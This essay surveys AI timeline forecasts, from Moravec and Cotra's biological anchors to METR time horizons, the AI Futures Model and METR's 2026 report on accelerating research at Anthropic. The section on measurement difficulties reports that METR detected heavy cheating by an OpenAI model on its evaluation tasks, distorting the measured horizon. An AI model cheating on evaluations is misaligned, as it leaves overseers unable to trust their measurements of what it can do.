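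An expected slowdown in growth stretches the late part of the distribution. Suppose d follows a bell curve with a median of 6 and s = 3. With steady growth of 0.6 a year, the 10th percentile is 3.6 years away, the median 10 years and the 90th percentile 16.4 years. If growth falls to 0.2 a year after ten years, the 10th percentile and the median do not change, but the 90th percentile moves to 29.2 years. The distribution of dates is then skewed to the right, even though the uncertainty about the requirement is symmetrical.

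Uncertainty about g also matters, and more so when the requirement is far off. If g is between 0.5 and 0.7, a gap of 6 orders of magnitude takes 8.6 to 12 years to close, and a gap of 12 takes 17 to 24.

### Hardware to match a brain

Early forecasts compared computers directly with brains. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated from the workings of the retina that a brain performs about 10 trillion (10¹³) operations a second. He extrapolated the speed of supercomputers and expected them to match the brain in about 2010, leading to human-level AI at around the same time. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow. In 2001 Ray Kurzweil used a higher estimate of 2 × 10¹⁶ operations a second and predicted that a $1,000 computer would reach it in 2023. According to Convergence Analysis' *Timelines to Transformative AI*, Kurzweil has predicted since 1999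 that human-level AI will arrive in 2029, and he still held that view in March 2024.

Moravec's hardware forecast was excellent, but he forecast the wrong quantity. The brain's speed suggests how much computing it takes to run a mind, and modern AI systems take far more computing to train than to run. A computer matching Moravec's estimate of the brain's speed would need over 300 billion years to perform 10³² operations, one of the lower estimates of the training requirement in the next major forecast.

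### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, corrected this in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) by estimating the computation needed for training. She was forecasting "transformative AI", which would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Such AI might not match people at every kind of intellectual work, so her dates are only a rough guide to human-level AI.

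Cotra asked how many operations it would take to train transformative AI with 2020 algorithms. No such AI existed to measure, so she used six comparisons with biology, which she called anchors. The weights below are hers, and the medians come from a summary by Epoch AI.

| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median requirement (operations) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's activity from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
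| Short horizon | A brain-sized network that learns from examples lasting up to 17 minutes | 10³² | 20% |
| Genome | A network with as many adjustable values as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network, with examples of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | A brain-sized network, with examples of 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 15% |
| Evolution | The activity of all animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
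| None of these | More than any anchor predicts | – | 10% |

For the lifetime anchor, Cotra estimated that the brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, or 10²⁴ over a billion seconds of growing up. She then raised this total at least a thousandfold, partly because AI systems need much more experience than people do. GPT-3, for example, had trained on about a hundred lifetimes' worth of reading. For the evolution anchor, she assumed that a typical ancestor's brain did no more computation than a tiny worm's. A population of about 10²¹ such animals, each performing 10⁴ operations a second, would perform 10⁴¹ operations over 10¹⁶ seconds.

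The three horizon anchors use a formula for training a neural network:

training computation = F × H × KPᵅ

F is the computation per second of experience, which Cotra set at 10¹⁶, ten times the brain's. P is the number of adjustable values in the network, about 3 × 10¹⁴. KPᵅ is the number of examples a network of this size needs, where α is about 0.8. H is the *effective horizon length*, the amount of experience it takes to tell whether a change to the network has helped. A system that answers customers' calls can learn from a few seconds of conversation, but one that has to learn new skills over several months may need examples that long. Going from one-second examples to one-year examples multiplies the computation required by about 30 million. Cotra considered H her biggest source of uncertainty.

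She also took into account that nobody had yet built transformative AI. The largest training run of 2019 took about 10²³ operations, so she ruled out requirements below that and reduced the probability of those up to 10²⁷, reasoning that companies would already have paid for such a profitable system. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's distribution and 10% of the short-horizon one. In the "none of these" case, she assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century.

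To estimate when there would be enough computing power to train transformative AI, Cotra assumed that spending on the largest training run would rise quickly until 2025 and then double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest economy's output. The price of computing would halve every two and a half years, and algorithmic efficiency would double every two to three years. The resulting forecast gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and about 78% by 2100.

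The weighted medians in the table have a standard deviation of about three orders of magnitude, not counting the wide spread within each anchor. Cotra's assumptions imply growth of about 0.4 orders of magnitude a year after 2025, so differences between the anchors alone contribute about eight years to the standard deviation of the date.

Two years later, Cotra brought her personal forecast forward to 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036, 50% by 2040 and 60% by 2050, according to Convergence Analysis. The probability rises by nearly four points a year in the late 2030s but by only one point a year in the 2040s. A slowdown in the growth of computing would produce this pattern, because any computing requirement not met by 2040 would take much longer to meet.

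### Automation and imitation

Tom Davidson extended Cotra's model in 2023. In his version, AI takes over a growing share of tasks as effective compute increases, rather than transformative AI arriving all at once. His central estimate was that going from 20% of tasks to all of them takes four more orders of magnitude of effective compute. That would take four years if effective compute grew by one order of magnitude a year, but AI that can do part of the research on chips and algorithms speeds up the growth. This feedback moves the late part of the distribution earlier, while limits on spending move it later. Adding the feedback moved the median from 2053 to 2043, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective from February 2026.

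Also in 2023, Matthew Barnett and colleagues at Epoch AI proposed a "direct approach" that does not use the brain as a reference. It estimates how much computation it would take to train a model whose writing an expert judge cannot tell from a person's. A language model's *loss* measures how badly it predicts the next word. The amount by which the loss exceeds its theoretical minimum, ε, is also the average evidence per word that a machine wrote the text. An ideal judge needs about ln(100)/ε words to reach odds of 100 to 1, or about 4,600 words if ε is 0.001. If a model can write whole scientific papers that nobody can tell from real ones, it can presumably do much of the thinking behind them. Barnett treats the computation estimate as an upper limit, because an AI could be just as capable without imitating people perfectly.

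Epoch AI's interactive model combines this requirement with forecasts of investment, hardware prices and algorithmic progress to give a probability for each year. The advantage over Cotra's method is that researchers can measure how loss falls as computation increases. But the result depends heavily on the length of the text the AI has to produce. In language models, ε is roughly proportional to computation raised to the power −0.15, so a text ten times as long raises the requirement by more than six orders of magnitude. That is more than the five orders of magnitude between the medians of Cotra's short-horizon and long-horizon anchors.

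### Faster growth than anyone assumed

Astral Codex Ten concludes that Cotra's median is about twenty years too late, mainly because algorithmic efficiency improved by about 200% a year instead of the roughly 30% she expected. Her estimates of spending and hardware prices were close.

Cotra had relied mostly on a single study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 program, had halved every 16 months. She lengthened the halving time to two or three years because she thought progress would be slower on harder problems, and said that she had spent less time on this input than on any other. Later research suggested shortening it instead, because progress can be ten times faster on hard tasks, where many improvements remain to be found, than on easy ones such as matching AlexNet.

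The recent estimates in this table come from Epoch AI's data, which John Crox used in 2025 to update Davidson's model.

| Input | Cotra's assumption for 2025 onwards | Recent estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest training run | 1.4-fold a year | 2.5-fold |
| Operations per dollar | 1.3-fold | 1.35- to 1.6-fold |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3- to 1.4-fold | 3-fold |
| Effective compute | About 2.5-fold | 10- to 12-fold |

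The middle of Cotra's anchors was about twelve orders of magnitude more compute than GPT-3 used. Effective compute would take 30 years to grow that much at 2.5-fold a year, but less than 12 years at the 10.7-fold rate that Astral Codex Ten quotes. When Crox put the new growth rates into Davidson's model, the date for full automation of the economy moved from about 2040 to late 2034. He also lowered the compute requirement by almost four orders of magnitude, because he assumed that the best systems of late 2024 could already automate 2.5% of AI research tasks. The two changes together moved the date to about 2030. Much of the shift therefore comes from a guess about the share of tasks that AI could already automate, which is far harder to measure than spending or chip prices.

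The claim that Cotra was off by twenty years also goes further than the evidence. The growth rates clearly show that her inputs were too low, but transformative AI has not arrived, so nobody can yet compare her median with the true date. The median expert on the 2026 forecasting panel still expects AGI in the 2050s. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, made a better-supported criticism: the model should have used distributions for the growth rates instead of single values. As a result, it gave less than a 10% chance to dates that many forecasters now consider the most likely.

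The growth of algorithmic efficiency is still the least certain input. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares Epoch AI's estimate that the computation needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months, Dario Amodei's guess that efficiency grows fourfold a year, and Gundlach and colleagues' estimate of threefold a year. These rates are similar, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears because Gundlach's team worked from the prices of using models and Epoch AI from the computation used to train them.

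MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds a far higher rate, 16- to 60-fold a year, for models released between 2023 and 2025. This is how fast the computing power needed to reproduce existing AI abilities falls. It probably overstates how fast the frontier advances, because a small model can learn from a larger one's output, while the developer of the most capable model has no better model to learn from. The usual figure could still be too low if developers with better algorithms also tend to do the biggest training runs, because a statistical analysis would then attribute some of the improvement from algorithms to the size of the runs.

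The supply of hardware was still growing fast in late 2026. The total computing power of Google's AI chips shipped through its partner Broadcom doubled between the second and third quarters, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Epoch AI* cites Epoch AI figures showing that total capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, although the underlying data cover only 10% to 20% of the world's AI computing clusters.

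Some sources of growth are temporary. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic said that the pace at which they were increasing the computation for reasoning training in early 2025 could last only another year or two. Spending can't keep growing 2.5-fold a year for long either. By about 2030 the next generation of data centres would cost each leading company hundreds of billions of dollars, and serving customers would cost roughly as much again.

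### Whether brains are a useful guide

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the dangers of advanced AI, argued in 2021 that biological anchors are close to worthless. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict human-level AI for the year when computers could draw 20 watts, because people know enough about metabolism and microchips to see that brains and computers use energy in completely different ways. Yudkowsky thinks they use computation just as differently, and that comparing the amounts they use seems reasonable only because nobody understands how either would turn computation into general intelligence.

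On this view, the date depends on how much hardware there is, how much researchers know, and how much hardware they need given what they know. Moravec could graph only the first. Cotra included algorithmic progress, but Yudkowsky doubted that a steady rate of improvement can represent the effect of new ideas. At her rate, algorithms became about fifty times as efficient between 2006 and 2021, so someone with fifty times the computing power should have been able to reproduce the best AI of 2021 with the methods of 2006. That is very hard to believe, because researchers in 2006 could barely train networks more than a few layers deep. Yudkowsky expected new methods to need less computing power than Cotra's anchors imply, so he expected AI sooner than she did.

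Holden Karnofsky, who then led Open Philanthropy, replied that the anchors are meant to set limits on the date rather than pinpoint it. If a brute-force method would work at some price, developers who can afford it will use either that method or a cheaper one. Even the evolution anchor helps set a limit, because if any student could rerun the whole of evolution for $1,000, it would be strange to expect human-level AI to take another five hundred years.

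This reply holds only if the brute-force method would work. Yudkowsky suspected that it would not, and that GPT-3's design, scaled up to the size of a brain, would stop improving at about the level he expected of GPT-4. Systems such as GPT-6 Astra are far beyond that level. Their developers also added new kinds of training, so they are not a pure test, but they make an early ceiling much less plausible. Astral Codex Ten adds that no change of method since 2020 has been large enough to break the trends, although Yudkowsky was right that 2050 was too late a guess. The evolution anchor is a weaker limit than it appears, because its 10⁴¹ operations cover only the animals' brains, not the computation needed to simulate the world they evolved in.

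Karnofsky's argument justifies using the anchors to argue against very late dates, but not to rule out early ones, since a better method could meet the requirement at any time. Cotra thought her model would overstate the chance of transformative AI in the first few years, when data, testing and regulation could hold developers back, and understate it in the long run, when they would have other methods.

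### The anchors at 2026 growth rates

xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimates took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Threefold gains in efficiency each year since 2020, and 10.7-fold growth in effective compute since Grok-3, make the largest training runs at the end of 2026 equivalent to roughly 10³⁰ operations at 2020 efficiency. This is already a hundred times the median of the lifetime anchor, which now looks wrong.

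The table shows when effective compute would reach the medians of the other anchors. The right-hand column assumes that growth falls at the start of 2031 to 2.5-fold a year, the rate Cotra expected for the long run.

| Anchor | Growth stays at 10.7-fold | Growth slows in 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 2028 | 2028 |
| Genome | 2029 | 2029 |
| Medium horizon | 2031 | 2031 |
| Long horizon | 2033 | 2038 |
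| Evolution | 2037 | 2048 |

The slowdown delays the evolution anchor by about ten years but barely affects the first three. If we remove the lifetime anchor and scale up Cotra's other weights to fill the gap, the median still falls within the medium-horizon anchor, at around 2031. A tenfold error in the starting point would shift dates before the slowdown by about a year and dates after it by two and a half years.

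These are the dates by which a developer could afford the computation. Someone who thinks the right training data or a necessary idea will still be missing then would need to add a delay to every row.

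## Extrapolating what AI systems can do

A forecaster who starts from computing power has to guess how much of it human-level AI needs. Measuring what AI systems can already do and extending the trend avoids that guess, but the forecaster still has to guess how much ability would be enough to count as human-level.

Most forecasts of this kind use the *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system can complete at a stated success rate. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the measure in 2025, when the best systems had an even chance of completing a task that takes a person just under two hours. By November 2026, that task length had risen to about a working week.

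### How METR measures a time horizon

METR uses tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a computer can score automatically. It pays professionals with about five years' experience to do the tasks as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of each task. An AI system then makes six attempts at every task, and METR checks the attempts for cheating. The last step, described in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, is to fit a logistic curve, which can be written as

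p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

Here p is the chance that the system completes a task that takes a person time t. The 50% horizon is h, because p is one half when t = h, and k sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. METR also reports an 80% horizon, which is usually about a fifth of the 50% one, so k is about 0.86. A system with this k and a 50% horizon of 40 hours has an 80% horizon of 8 hours and, if the curve held for very short tasks, a 99% horizon of 12 minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because estimating them would take many more short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the estimate.

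A two-hour horizon refers to how long a task would take a person, and the AI system usually finishes several times faster. Its chance of success varies among tasks of the same length. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always completed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR times people who are new to the project, like a freelancer or a recent hire, so they take longer than someone who already knows the code.

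### Faster doubling, harder measurement

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) puts the 50% horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and reports that the best systems' horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. METR raised the number of tasks from 170 to 228 in January 2026, and its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives the doubling times for both sets of tasks.

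| Period | 2025 tasks | 2026 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The change of tasks alone cut the doubling time since 2023 by a fifth. The estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, and the estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214. The doubling time since 2019 barely changed, partly because METR kept its old estimates for the earliest models.

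Measurements of the strongest systems are the least reliable. In January the best estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes, with a range from 170 to 729. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest. In May, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its tasks. Only five of the 228 tasks take a person that long, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

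Cheating made the problem worse. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run with the same tools. The horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. Leaving out those attempts gave 71 hours, with a range that R&D World reports as 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these numbers robust. Counting cheating as success instead of failure adds 4.6 doublings, or about a year and a half of progress at one doubling every four months.

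METR responded with a new set of tasks, many of them longer or more open-ended. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) used these tasks for an update on 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. That rate is close to what the older data suggest. The horizon rose from 320 minutes for Opus 4.5 in November 2025 to 40 hours for Astra when OpenAI released it in September, which is 2.9 doublings in a little over nine months, or one every 3.2 months. The two figures come from different tasks, so this is only a rough check.

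A doubling of the time horizon may not always mean the same amount of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The best systems passed through this easier range between early 2023, when GPT-4 was at about 3.5 minutes, and early 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached an hour. Trends fitted to those years probably exaggerate the underlying speed of progress. This effect cannot explain the rapid growth since late 2025, because the best horizons were already above five hours by then.

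### From a horizon to a date

If the horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate, the date at which it reaches a chosen target is

date = now + doubling time × log₂(target / current)

If the best 80% horizon is 3.1 hours in May 2026 and the target is 2,000 hours, about a working year, the horizon has to grow 645-fold, which is 9.3 doublings. It would reach the target in June 2029 (37 months) if it doubles every four months, and in October 2031 (65 months) if it doubles every seven.

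The table starts from a newer value, Astra's 80% horizon of about 8 hours in November 2026. This assumes that Astra's horizon of a working week is a 50% horizon, as METR's headline figures normally are. The four-month trend from May would have given about 9 hours by November, so AI progress was close to that trend and the 2029 date moves by only a month.

| Target at 80% success | Doublings | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
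|---|---|---|---|
| 170 hours (a working month) | 4.4 | May 2028 | June 2029 |
| 2,000 hours (a year) | 8.0 | July 2029 | July 2031 |
| 6,000 hours (three years) | 9.6 | January 2030 | June 2032 |
| 20,000 hours (ten years) | 11.3 | August 2030 | June 2033 |
| 200,000 hours (a hundred years) | 14.6 | October 2031 | May 2035 |

An error in the starting value makes little difference, since a true figure of 4 hours or 16 would move the date by only one doubling time. For any fixed target, the doubling time matters most because it multiplies the number of doublings needed. Lengthening it from four months to seven delays the date in the 2,000-hour row by two years, as much as raising the target 64-fold would at the four-month rate.

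The weakest input is still the time horizon a system needs before it can replace software engineers. More data will narrow the range of doubling times, but no experiment so far can determine this requirement. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that in early 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project cut his median estimate of it from three years to one because he found Claude Opus 4.6 so impressive. At four months per doubling, that change moves the predicted date about six months earlier. By August the group thought it unclear whether any finite horizon would be enough.

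Human-level AI has even less of a natural target time horizon, because it covers work that METR's tasks leave out. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applies a similar method to other abilities, including self-driving and computer use. It finds similar exponential trends but very different horizons, and METR expects the horizons for all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. The horizon for software alone is therefore not enough to predict when AI will reach human level in the slowest kinds of work.

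Steady doubling is also an assumption. A system that can handle a year-long project might need few new skills for a two-year one, in which case each doubling should take less time than the one before. If the first takes four months and each later one takes 10% less, AI systems would reach the 2,000-hour target after 23 months instead of 32, and the 200,000-hour target after 31 instead of 58. Even infinitely many doublings would take only 40 months in total, so AI systems would reach every target, however long, by the spring of 2030. METR found that a steady exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a curve of this kind. But the doubling time has shortened since then, and the two assumptions give the most different forecasts at the long horizons for which there are no measurements.

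### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project tries to account for this acceleration by simulating what happens when AI takes over AI research. Its AI Futures Model, published at the end of December 2025, has three stages. In the first, AI automates coding. This stage ends at the Automated Coder (AC) milestone, when an AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the second, AI acquires *research taste*, the skill of choosing experiments worth running and drawing the right conclusions from them, which leads to the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). In the third, AI researchers improve AI with little human help, leading to Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) and beyond.

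The main inputs are the growth of computing power, the number of human researchers, the effective compute needed for an AC, and the rates at which coding ability and research taste improve with effective compute. Better AI coders let a company run experiments sooner. The experiments produce better algorithms, which raise effective compute and make the next AI system a better coder. This loop slows because experiments need computing power as well as labour, and because good ideas get harder to find. In August the group added a third limiting factor, which is that an improved algorithm has no effect on what AI can do until someone trains a system with it.

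At first the model relied on METR's time horizons to set the effective compute needed for an AC. Because the target horizon was so uncertain, the August version added two alternatives, company revenue and *coding uplift*, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it. The authors prefer uplift. Their simplest version, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median inputs were an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an AC:

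5 × log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) = 21 months

That gives May 2028. The target is easier to reason about than a time horizon, but the present value is harder to measure. In an April survey, Anthropic's staff reported an average speed-up of four times. A METR study published in February found a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times. METR thought this was too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Starting from 1.2 instead of 2 delays the AC by almost a year, to May 2029.

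The forecasts moved earlier in every revision during 2026. The August ranges run from the 10th to the 90th percentile.

| Forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | AC | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | – |
| April | AC | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | – |
| August | AC | November 2027 (January 2027 – April 2030) | January 2030 (June 2027 – October 2070) | January 2029 (January 2027 – January 2050) |
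| November | SAR | Probably 2027 | Probably 2027 | Probably 2027 |

In April, the TED-AI medians also moved earlier by about a year and a half. The main reasons were METR's new tasks, the strong results of newly tested models, and shorter estimates of the doubling time, which fell from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. The changes in August were small, and the three ways of predicting an AC gave similar dates, which the authors found somewhat encouraging. Kokotajlo's range still covers only a little over three years, while Lifland's covers forty-three, nearly all of it after the median.

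The November change was much larger than it looks in the table, because a SAR is a harder milestone than an AC. In August, Lifland gave even odds that AI would be able to replace programmers by the start of 2030. Twelve weeks later, Lifland expected AI to be able to replace both programmers and researchers by the end of 2027.

### METR's report on Anthropic

The biggest reason for this change was a report METR published on 5 November. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, where they examined data on computing, staffing and AI use and held about fifteen interviews. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani (2026) note that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, though the companies give it free use of their models.

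METR concluded that Anthropic's models had been improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and then. The published evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the score had been rising 1.9 times as fast as in the earlier period, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR would not be surprised if the true figure for Anthropic were 1.3 or 3.

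METR also guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors had probably helped to start it in late 2025. This matters for forecasting because a speed-up caused by large chip purchases ends when those purchases stop growing, whereas one caused by AI should get stronger as AI improves.

Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together. METR judged in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's mid-July models had plausibly already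 crossed the company's own early-warning threshold for automated research.

METR saw evidence that outsiders did not, so the forecast depends on trusting METR's judgment, and METR's own range is wide. The missing evidence is no reason to think the estimate is too high.

### How the November forecast was made

Lifland and colleagues first converted METR's figures into a speed-up due to AI alone. The measured pace was 1.9 times the old one, and they attributed 80% of the increase to AI, which gives a speed-up of about 1.7 times. That speed-up came five months earlier than in the *AI 2027* scenario. In August, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model.

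They then estimated the arrival of a SAR in several ways.

| Method | SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth of research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the labour uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
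| Tom Davidson's toy model of AI improving its own software | Some time in 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |
| The same, keeping only runs that also had a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026 | Later than February 2027 |

The two dates for research taste differ because only one calculation includes uncertainty about the inputs. The date for uplift per ECI point is December if the staff's reports are accurate, and July if AI gave no meaningful help a year earlier, so that the whole speed-up has happened since. Davidson's model predicts superintelligence in about a year, but only if software improvements alone can sustain the acceleration. The first three methods ignore further acceleration from automation, so Lifland and colleagues think their dates may be too late. Self-reports of uplift, however, may be too high.

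These results agree more closely than independent evidence would, because nearly all of them use METR's estimate or Anthropic's own figures. A mistake in either would shift most of the results in the table in the same direction.

Keeping only the runs that match 1.7 is also questionable because the model gave that observation less than a 4% chance, so either the observation or the model is wrong. Someone who trusted the model in August should believe in a speed-up somewhat below 1.7, because METR's range includes values that were much more likely under the model. If Anthropic's overall pace is 1.3 times the old one, AI's share of the speed-up is only about 1.24. If the model is wrong, the few runs that match November may do so for the wrong reasons. Lifland and colleagues looked for the error in their model and reached no firm conclusion.

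Overall, they judged that if nobody deliberately slows down, a SAR will probably arrive in 2027 and TED-AI has a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. Most methods in the table stop at a SAR, so the TED-AI figure depends more on the full model and the authors' judgment.

### How much help AI must be giving

Ajeya Cotra, whose biological anchors had pointed to the 2050s, considered METR's report the most important news about AI risk in a couple of years. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra 2026), she calculates how much faster researchers must be working if AI has doubled the overall pace of progress. If larger training runs and better algorithms contribute equally to the growth of effective compute, and only algorithmic progress speeds up, it must become three times as fast to double the overall pace. Research also needs computing power for experiments.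 In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, progress rises with the square root of labour, so tripling the rate of algorithmic progress takes nine times as much labour.

Cotra's range for the speed-up at this step is four to nine times. She raises it to about ten because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. A tenfold speed-up would let each researcher do ten days' work in one day. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve.

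Others at METR had expected the pace to double with a much smaller speedup of researchers. In a July note on Anthropic, METR (2026) guessed that overall research speed would double when researchers were about 3.5 times as fast. By Cotra's arithmetic, that would speed up algorithmic progress by a factor of 1.9 and overall progress by a factor of only about 1.4. The disagreement affects estimates of when a SAR will arrive. If the pace doubles only when researchers are ten times as fast, AI must already do most of their work by then, and a SAR is close. AI could still have a long way to go if a 3.5-fold speedup is enough.

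Cotra adds that a simple extrapolation, in which faster progress produces better AI and so still faster progress, leads to superintelligence within a year. Zvi Mowshowitz draws the same conclusion in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), noting that METR observed no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop the acceleration. OpenAI is more cautious about timing. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had built an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined tasks of a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher, still under human supervision, by March 2028. It warns that bottlenecks will probably keep overall progress slower than the growth in measures such as code written or experiments run.

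### Benchmark tasks and ordinary work

METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. Most jobs lack all of these features. METR found that AI systems do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes the most detailed case that this invalidates the forecasts. It compares horizons estimated from ECI scores with what OpenAI and Google report about their own staff's use of AI. At 80% success, the estimates are 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. For the best systems in September, Naam's conversion from ECI scores gives a horizon of 26.7 hours, while the companies' data imply about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October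 than the forecasts predicted.

Part of this gap comes from using an 80% success rate. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete, without human help, 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours. That suggests a 50% horizon of a little under three hours, roughly a thirteenth of a working week. The gap is still large, but less than half as large as the one Naam found.

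Naam also discusses the objection that some of the tasks people give to AI are impossible. Suppose 15% are, because the instructions are wrong or information is missing. A system must then complete 94% of the possible tasks to complete 80% of all tasks. On METR's curve, a system with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would have an 80% horizon of 1.6 hours instead of 8. If 20% of tasks were impossible, no system could have an 80% horizon. The 15% figure is invented, but a modest number of bad tasks could account for much of the difference.

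Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* gives a smaller estimate of the gap. The horizon for typical tasks inside AI companies seemed to be only two or three times shorter than METR's, and the gap was not growing quickly. But for software tasks that are easy and cheap to check, the horizon was about twenty times longer than METR's, when the author had expected it to be only four times longer. Horizons can differ this much between kinds of programming, so AI systems don't have one general level of ability that a forecaster can extrapolate.

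A constant gap only delays the forecast. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or twenty months at the four-month rate. A widening gap would undermine the forecasts much more, because the doubling time would then be longer for ordinary work, and the doubling time affects the date most. Naam's evidence that the gap is widening covers four months at one company, and Naam had little data from Anthropic, where METR found the acceleration.

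Tests on ordinary work support the basic complaint. Epoch AI gave tasks from its own daily work to six models, including the two with the highest ECI scores. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard the organisation expects of an employee.

### A speed-up at one company

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had seen no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate. The company's newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and investment.

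This is some evidence against the view that AI has doubled the pace at Anthropic. Google's researchers also have strong AI tools, so if such tools were enough to double the pace, the effect should be visible at Google too. The evidence fits better with the low end of METR's range and with the figure of 1.4 for all developers.

Human-level AI arrives when the first company builds it, so the fastest developer matters more than the average one. Anthropic may have better coding systems, or may have reorganised its research around them sooner. Google's account has also become less clear. The News International reports that, in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the recent gains. The interview and the October report may refer to different periods, since the report came out weeks earlier.

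### Whether automating research is enough

The philosopher Toby Ord doubts that automated coding is enough to bring about human-level AI. Writing code takes up much of an AI researcher's day, but a company with unlimited free programmers would still have to decide which ideas to try, wait for experiments to run and work out what the results mean.

This is a sound criticism of forecasts that stop at an AC. The AI Futures Model partly addresses it by treating research taste as a separate stage, and METR's report concerns the overall pace of progress, which depends on more than coding. But METR measured that pace with benchmarks of well-specified tasks. A company that used AI to produce more training exercises with checkable answers could quickly raise its scores on such benchmarks without improving its AI's judgment.

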